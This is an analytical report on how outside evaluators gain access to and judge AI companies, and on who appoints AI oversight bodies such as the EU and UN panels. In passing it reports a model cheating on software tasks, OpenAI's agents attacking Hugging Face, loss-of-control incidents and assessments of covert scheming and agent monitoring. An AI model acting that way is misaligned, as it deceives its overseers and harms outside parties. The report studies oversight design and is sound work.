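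"Employee-like access" has no agreed definition. In October, METR suggested that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). On 14 October, METR also proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly, and tell readers about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

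Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted stricter terms. Reuters reported the same week that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared their trade secrets would be exposed. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had recently become more open.

### What evaluators accepted before

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under these terms, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract terms were also confidential, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to.

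OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives a company more discretion than the confidentiality check, because the company and the evaluators may disagree about what is accurate, and the company makes the final decision.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. The post still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and told readers not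 to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The warning was justified, because a company has the most reason to use its formal rights when a finding could seriously damage it. OpenAI's willingness to approve an embarrassing post is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a finding that could stop a release.

Outsiders also worked inside OpenAI under two other arrangements that summer. According to Mother Jones, after the Hugging Face attack, three researchers from METR and another nonprofit had two days on site to investigate, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

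The other was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

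That last restriction matters more than the redactions, because readers who don't know that something is missing can't allow for it and will take the summary as complete.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

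Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. On this point METR got roughly what it had proposed the day before.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less. Reuters describes three tiers:

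- On the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- On the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
- On the third, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those on the second. METR is the only one so far.

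Anthropic says an evaluator of advanced models needs expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish its observations without prior restriction, but evaluators in the first tier need permission to publish. Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which puts SecureBio in much the same position as an arbitrator hoping for reappointment. A reassuring report from the first tier therefore deserves less weight than one from METR, even if its writers are equally competent.

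Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is good for access, but bank examiners work for a public authority, so the bank doesn't choose them and can't ask them to leave, and the authority can order the bank to change what it does. METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation. METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings regulators mostly keep secret.

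### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each organisation a separate task on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of each task in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward such subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
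- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.) The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will analyse models during training and help OpenAI fix problems.

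Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. This looks like contract work to thezvi, which seems right. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent check.

METR's assessment is narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed "a broad survey of misalignment". METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. Within the training run OpenAI chose, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but it won't find problems that arise in other runs. The toxicologists in the earlier example had the same difficulty, because they could see only the records of short exposures.

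None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices.

### Whether OpenAI approves individual assessors

Mother Jones reported that OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams "in many cases", but didn't say which cases or quote a clause. Transluce's published terms confirm this for its own staff. The claim rests on Mother Jones's report for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. The claim is plausible because OpenAI is unlikely to let people into its offices without checking who they are. Anthropic probably had some say over the six people from METR for the same reason, though it is unclear whether it approved each of them individually.

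The power to turn down individual researchers probably matters less than the choice of organisation. If OpenAI turned down a Transluce researcher, Transluce could offer another who uses the same methods and works with the same colleagues. These two researchers would probably be more alike than two people picked at random from Luther Terry's list of 150. The harm would be greater if the rejected researcher were the only person who knew how to find a particular kind of failure, which can easily happen in a small field.

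OpenAI chose the organisations itself, and no opposing party had to agree. But it could have found more lenient judges than METR and Apollo, which have both published unwelcome findings about its models. Even thezvi, who criticises the terms, calls all four organisations good picks.

Transluce has promised to report what extra access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It could do the same for staff by publishing how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected. Readers could then see whether OpenAI had used its power to reject staff, without anyone having to name the people rejected.

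### The terms compared

The published terms are fullest for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Company approves individuals | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Pay | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
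| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an internal risk team's, with three exceptions | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | As a colleague would, with the same exceptions | Staff OpenAI selects, others after OpenAI is told | Researchers OpenAI provides |
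| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| If the two sides disagree | METR can criticise redactions in public | Apollo can publish the limits on its work | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and publish the limits |

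OpenAI's current terms are better for evaluators than its earlier ones. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions, but Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

This right gives OpenAI a reason to redact sparingly. If Apollo writes that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion, many readers will assume that the evidence made OpenAI look bad. The right does less for a reader who wants to check the conclusion, because the evidence is still missing.

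### Who may speak to the assessors

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

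By choosing whom an evaluator may interview, a company can influence a finding even if it has no say over who the evaluator is. Suppose 200 people work on a model, and ten of them have seen it misbehave in a way that nobody wrote down. An assessor who picks fifteen of the 200 at random has a 55% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If the company picks the fifteen and leaves out those ten, the chance is zero, although everybody the assessor meets may answer truthfully. (The figures are invented.)

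OpenAI might not know which ten to leave out, and it says assessors may ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. But an employee who wants to report something awkward can't do it quietly. This is a serious weakness in an arrangement meant to uncover problems the company has missed or would prefer not to discuss.

Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

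OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting such a rule. An engineer may be guessing, or describing a test that a colleague has since corrected, and a report that treated such remarks as findings would mislead people. Apollo can satisfy the rule by confirming a remark independently, as a reporter would normally do by looking for a second source. The rule matters most when OpenAI controls the only other record and Apollo can't see it.

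### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

By 12 October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the apparent reason was that the three had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. It is not publicly settled whether they did.

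Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week of the dismissal outside evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why this was still being negotiated when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

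The main complaint from the people the company just fired is that the access falls short of what Altman promised. They aren't neutral witnesses, but the complaint doesn't depend on their word, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The dismissals may affect the assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee deciding what to tell an Apollo researcher now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outside evaluators, and may well say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating in writing what employees may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic lets employees talk to METR as they would to a colleague, with three listed exceptions, which is an easier rule to follow.

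Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the risks of letting those companies supervise themselves. Putting outside evaluators inside a company is supposed to improve on self-supervision, but how much it does depends partly on whether the company's own staff feel safe helping them.

### What the public gets to read

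Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore read evidence that the public can't, and question the company's executives about it. It also hears Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. But the published terms don't require OpenAI to act on anything Transluce finds.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger limit than the redactions. OpenAI has said its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, and if that model behaves worse than any released one, the committee will find out but the public won't. Such a model can still endanger outsiders even though, as OpenAI would presumably point out, they can't use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside the company.

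METR's work at Anthropic shows what the public can gain from an evaluator who sees a company's private report. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found an overall effect above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa (2026), who gives this account in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence.

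Both points are fair. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two, and only someone with access to the private version could have pointed it out. But readers have to trust METR's correction much as they had to trust Anthropic's original statement.

They have some reason to trust METR more, because it corrected Anthropic, the company that had given it access. That reason would be stronger if it were clear which answer Anthropic preferred, as it was clear that a tobacco company wanted to hear that cigarettes were safe. But Amodei had already named the speed of AI research as his first concern and called for the industry to slow down, so a higher figure supports his argument even if it makes his company look more dangerous.

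### Money and later jobs

Neither METR nor Transluce is taking payment for its work. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. With that much money from elsewhere, METR doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates, though it still depends on them for access.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, because the field needs stable funding. It added that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. That condition rules out a crude bribe, but an evaluator that depends on these fees would still have to worry about whether the company would hire it again.

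According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal may mean that Goodfire cares more about its own mission than about OpenAI's money. Still, few people would accept an auditor that the audited company had recently tried to buy.

Apollo's tie to OpenAI is professional. It has helped OpenAI stress-test its training methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training rewards something very similar. The earlier work gives Apollo expertise that few others have, but Apollo may also be judging methods it has already helped examine, which could make it slower to see a flaw it missed the first time.

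OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally bars people from taking certain jobs for a while after an assignment. It protects OpenAI's secrets if it keeps assessors from joining a rival, and it protects the public if it keeps them from joining OpenAI, because an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. An agreement could easily cover rivals but not OpenAI, so an evaluator who publishes its terms should say which employers the rule covers and for how long.

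### Why the companies want control

The companies' main argument is that evaluators who work for several AI developers could carry valuable ideas from one to another, or lose them to thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a company that lets METR see how it trains models can reasonably ask METR's staff to use devices that stay on the premises and to let the company check reports before publication.

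Protecting secrets is a good reason to remove details of a model's design from a report, but a much weaker reason to confine METR to a single training run or to make Apollo involve OpenAI before talking to an employee who isn't on the approved list. Apollo's staff have already agreed to keep what they learn confidential, and OpenAI can redact the report before anyone else reads it.

OpenAI also says that the field is new. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied to critics that assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has a point, since the existing standard, AEF-1, covers independent evaluations in general, and a short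 pilot is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong when outsiders work inside a company. But Anthropic had announced a wider arrangement a month earlier, so OpenAI didn't have to start from scratch.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's two reasons for the programme. OpenAI said that public reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. It also said that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

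California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Assessors picked by OpenAI are unlikely to reassure an official who already believes this.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and give assessors deeper access to the alignment tests, as well as information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. If OpenAI also lets assessors read internal messages and speak to any employee in private, it will have done much of what Altman promised.

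## Who appoints the members of new AI evaluation bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the evaluators who work inside them. The European Union and the United Nations have set up AI panels whose members no company can choose or reject. In the US, an agreement signed at the White House lets each company pick its own auditor, and California has passed two laws on who may do such work. These arrangements also differ in what the industry can block and what happens if the experts find a problem.

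### The EU's panel of 60

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise mainly on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Industry has seats on a separate advisory forum.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. The Commission selects members from people who answer a public call. Throughout their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule on contracts has to be flexible, because even a ChatGPT subscription is a contract, but it leaves the Commission to judge which contracts could affect a member's independence.

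A stricter draft from October 2024 would have required members to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final rule names employment and contracts but not shares. A former employee who still owns part of an AI company must declare the stake, and the Commission then decides whether it matters.

The rule also doesn't specify whether a contract held by an expert's employer counts. One of the 60 experts, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded and leads Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models under an agreement with the company. He sits on the panel in a personal capacity, and the Commission can keep a member off any task that would create a conflict of interest. It also publishes every member's declaration of interests, so outsiders can check whether it keeps members off those tasks.

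The companies had no veto over members, but national governments limited the Commission's choice. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the member states had to approve the regulation and used this to demand quotas. Each EU country gets at least one expert if a suitable person applies, and at most three. At least four fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready for the job.

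According to the European Commission's list of members, all 27 EU countries have someone on the panel, and 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Iceland or Norway. The nationality quotas may have reduced the panel's expertise, but they don't obviously favour the industry, because an expert's nationality is a poor guide to how strict they are.

Members depend on the Commission more than on any company. The Commission can renew their two-year terms, and it appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. Members may start work on a warning without being asked, but the regulation provides a fee only for tasks that the Commission's AI Office has requested. A member who wanted another term might hesitate to press for a warning that the Commission would find awkward.

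The panel's main power is to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. It isn't binding, and the Commission decides whether to investigate. But it matters more than most advice because the Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

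Companies can't keep a critic off the panel, but they have more influence over what the panel sees. If members need information from a company, one of them must make a request that at least a third of the panel (20 people) supports. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it. The office takes trade secrets into account, so a company can argue that its secrets are too sensitive for members to read.

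On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Arranging the meeting quickly would have been harder if the companies had first had to agree on who could attend.

### The UN's panel of 40

AI companies had no formal say in who joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports on the technology for all governments but does not regulate anyone. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General then invited applications and recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

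The panel's findings feed into a series of UN meetings on AI but don't automatically trigger any action. The panel has much less power than the EU's, so its value depends almost entirely on whether people believe what it reports.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel's first report gives readers too little reason to believe the panel is independent. The report names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It also doesn't explain how the 40 experts settled their disagreements, beyond a remark that no member endorses every point.

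Dignum and her co-authors say that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating it, so they are not wholly detached from it. Their request for declarations of interest is hard to argue with, since the EU publishes them for 60 people and the European Medicines Agency keeps them in a searchable database.

They also object that the report's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to those companies, even though the report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models. This objection would apply even if no panel member had a conflict of interest to declare. A panel that can't demand data can at least say which of its conclusions depend on a company's own claims.

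The complaint that the report emphasises the most advanced models and catastrophic risks is weaker, because any panel has to prioritise something. Tucker and colleagues point out that some prominent members study these subjects, but people usually study a danger because they think it is serious.

Before the panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a different structure in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts would exclude anyone working for industry or government or earning significant consulting fees from either. Its working groups, also of 15 to 20 people, could each include up to three experts with industry ties. Those experts could then help gather the evidence, while people without such ties would write the main report.

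Morse and colleagues' plan gives governments a much larger role. A council of 40 states would approve the core experts, and a two-thirds majority of the council could rewrite the report. Morse and colleagues think this would make governments take the report more seriously. But the two-thirds rule would also let 27 governments overrule the scientists on a question of fact. The plan also proposes footnotes recording which governments disagree, and these would do less damage.

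### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the safeguards "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

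Under the US AI accord, each company picks its own outside evaluator. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they can choose who judges them and help decide how they are tested.

A report that finds a problem goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

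Some of the sharpest complaints have come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that provides accredited AI assessments, calls the arrangement a giant loophole in *Schellman CEO* and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would probably gain business if the government required accreditation, but they are right about the incentive. A company that can choose any auditor and keep the report private has a reason to avoid a thorough one, who costs more and is more likely to cause trouble.

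Under the accord, the auditor's report does at least go to a board committee, rather than only to the managers whose work it criticises. That would help if the managers were hiding a problem from the board, but not if the board had approved the risk.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned a panel whose verdict would have affected large sums of money. Under their partnership, Microsoft had long stood to lose some of its rights when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that outperforms people at most valuable work. Until 2025, OpenAI could apparently decide for itself when it had reached AGI. That October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that required an "independent expert panel" to verify any such claim.

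The announcement didn't say who would choose the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two companies would appoint it but hadn't named any members or criteria. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* treated the question as open.

If the panel had confirmed a claim of AGI:

- OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft would have ended.
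- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030.

Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found.

If Microsoft and OpenAI both had to agree on the members, then parties with opposed interests would have appointed them jointly, as with DuPont and its neighbours. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. For every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar and gained about 27 cents in the value of its stake, ignoring taxes.

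But the two companies' interests conflicted only over money. Neither had a reason to choose members who would ask whether AGI was safe, and the panel wasn't going to rule on that. The panel also couldn't act until OpenAI claimed to have built AGI, so if OpenAI had built it and chosen not to say so, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

The panel might have needed accountants, because the definition of AGI may have depended on profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's account, cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In February 2026 the companies said their definition was unchanged, but they did not say publicly what it was.

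The companies seem to have dropped the AGI clause two months later. On 27 April they amended their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concludes from the wording about payments that the clause is gone. It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's rights to the research methods, but the panel had lost most of its purpose.

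Two companies that create a panel by contract can also agree to abolish it, and nobody else has a right to object. DuPont couldn't have abolished the C8 panel this way, because a court had approved the settlement and some 80,000 residents were relying on it. If the public is supposed to rely on a panel, someone other than the companies needs the power to keep it going.

### California's rules for auditors

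A government can also let companies choose their assessors but limit whom they may choose. California adopted two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026.

The first of these new bodies are the "independent verification organizations" listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). They will assess AI systems and models under a voluntary scheme run by California's Government Operations Agency. The law sets requirements for their expertise and takes effect on 1 January, according to a California State Senate press release from Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

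The second law requires individual auditors and firms to register, judging by the title in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A March 2026 version of the bill banned conflicts of interest and had the same state agency handle reports of misconduct, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

An auditor may be able to do a voluntary assessment under SB 813 without meeting AB 1405's rules for covered audits. A California State Assembly analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405 defines a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires, which would exclude voluntary assessments.

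Registration keeps out people who are unqualified or plainly conflicted, but it does little to stop a company from picking the most lenient of those who qualify. SB 813's scheme is voluntary, so a company that dislikes one organisation's approach can presumably try another or drop out.

Letting a company choose its assessor can matter even if all the assessors are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger, independently of the others. A company that goes to one has a 10% chance of getting a clean report on a dangerous model. If it can go to five and publish only the best report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real assessors who use similar tests would tend to miss the same things, which would make the second figure lower. A state could prevent this selective publication by making companies disclose every assessment they start, including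 those they abandon.

| Body | Who appoints | What companies can block | What follows from an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, within national quotas | No members, though trade secrets can limit the evidence | The Commission may investigate and restrict the model |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No members | Nothing automatic |
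| Auditor under the White House Accord | Each company | Any auditor | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel | Apparently the two companies | Any member, if both had to agree | Payments and exclusive rights would have continued |
| Organisations under California's SB 813 | Presumably each company, among those that meet the state's requirements | Any particular organisation, or the whole assessment | The company can leave the scheme |

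No body in the table has both publicly appointed members and the power to issue binding findings. The AGI panel came closest to having that power, and it was the least public of the bodies.

### Separating the choice from the payment

Several people have proposed that someone other than the companies should choose or pay AI assessors, as the researchers in Gujarat arranged for factory auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to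 leave each company after a set period.

The plan removes an assessor's fear of losing a client, but it lets whoever controls the fund choose the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This is practical because the companies have the money, but it lets them shape the fund's rules before anyone else joins. The Health Effects Institute handled this better by making the vehicle industry and its regulator equal partners.

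A fund also can't give an assessor access to a company's unreleased models. The company could pay its share and still refuse to let the chosen assessor see them. The plan needs a law or contract that requires the company to give access to any assessor the fund chooses.

A regulator could assign the assessors itself. The US came close to this with credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, agencies paid by banks had given top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up such a system.

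The main objection to having regulators assign assessors is that regulators have interests of their own. An agency that assigned the assessor will share the blame if the report is wrong, so it has some reason to defend the report. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may also assign lenient assessors. Drawing the assessor by lot avoids both problems but can assign a biologist to test a model's hacking skills. If the draw includes only hacking specialists, there may be just two or three organisations to choose from, and the draw then changes very little.

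The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, has focused on how deep an audit should go. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now sits on the EU's panel. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers compare audits quickly. But a deep audit can still mislead people if the auditor is friendly to the company, so the scheme needs separate rules on who chooses the auditor.

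All of these proposals face a shortage of qualified people without industry ties. Zenner would accept panel members with research grants or testing contracts from companies if enough of the others have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should generally use independent outside evaluators, but a company is exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

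The EU's panel suggests that the shortage of independent experts is less severe than companies might claim. Hundreds of people applied, and the Commission filled all 60 seats under a rule against employment by AI companies, while also meeting national quotas. But most of the members are academics who will mainly read evidence and give advice. Testing an unreleased model for weeks takes a team with engineers, computing power and secure equipment, and few organisations have such a team. It is therefore easier to justify excluding everyone with industry ties from judging the evidence than from producing it.

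### A worked example

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer wants to release a model that might be able to break into companies' networks.

1. A national science academy keeps a public list of 60 experts. It sets aside anyone who has worked for an AI developer, taken money from one or owned shares in one during the past two years. Suppose that 36 people remain.
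2. The academy draws 15 of the 36 by lot, in public.
3. The developer and the regulator each strike three names, at the same time and without giving reasons. Between nine and twelve people remain, depending on whether they strike any of the same people.
4. A second draw picks five of them.
5. For 20 business days the five have the same access as the developer's own security testers. A levy on all developers pays them a fixed fee, whatever they find.
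6. They answer one question, which the developer and the regulator agreed on before the first draw: with its planned safeguards, can the model break into a well-defended network without human help?
7. If at least three are satisfied that it can't, the developer may release the model, and the regulator may not block it over that danger. Otherwise the developer has to improve the safeguards, and the same five test it again.
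8. Either side can reopen the matter if important new evidence appears.

The last step corrects a weakness in the C8 settlement, under which a finding of no link permanently ended people's claims. The US Constitution would also require an American regulator to keep real power to reject the panel's answer.

Step 7 puts the burden of proof on the developer, which could matter more than the strikes. Suppose two members think the model can break in, two think it can't, and the fifth isn't sure. Under this rule the developer has to wait, because only two members are satisfied. If the rule had instead required three votes to block the release, the same five members would have let it go ahead. The developer and the regulator will therefore probably argue longer about this rule than about any one expert.

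The strikes could still remove knowledge that the panel needs. Suppose that two of the 15 understand a new kind of attack. Without strikes, a panel of five would have a 57% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer strikes both, the chance is zero. To limit the damage, anyone either side struck could still submit evidence and question the developer in front of the panel. The two experts could then explain the attack to the panel, although they couldn't vote.

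The design also depends on the regulator and the developer wanting different things. If the government is eager for the release, the regulator may strike the same strict experts as the developer, or waste its strikes. Another party, such as a consumer agency or a group of state attorneys general, would then have to take over the regulator's strikes. Someone would also need to watch the academy, because it can bias the list of 60 before anyone strikes a name.

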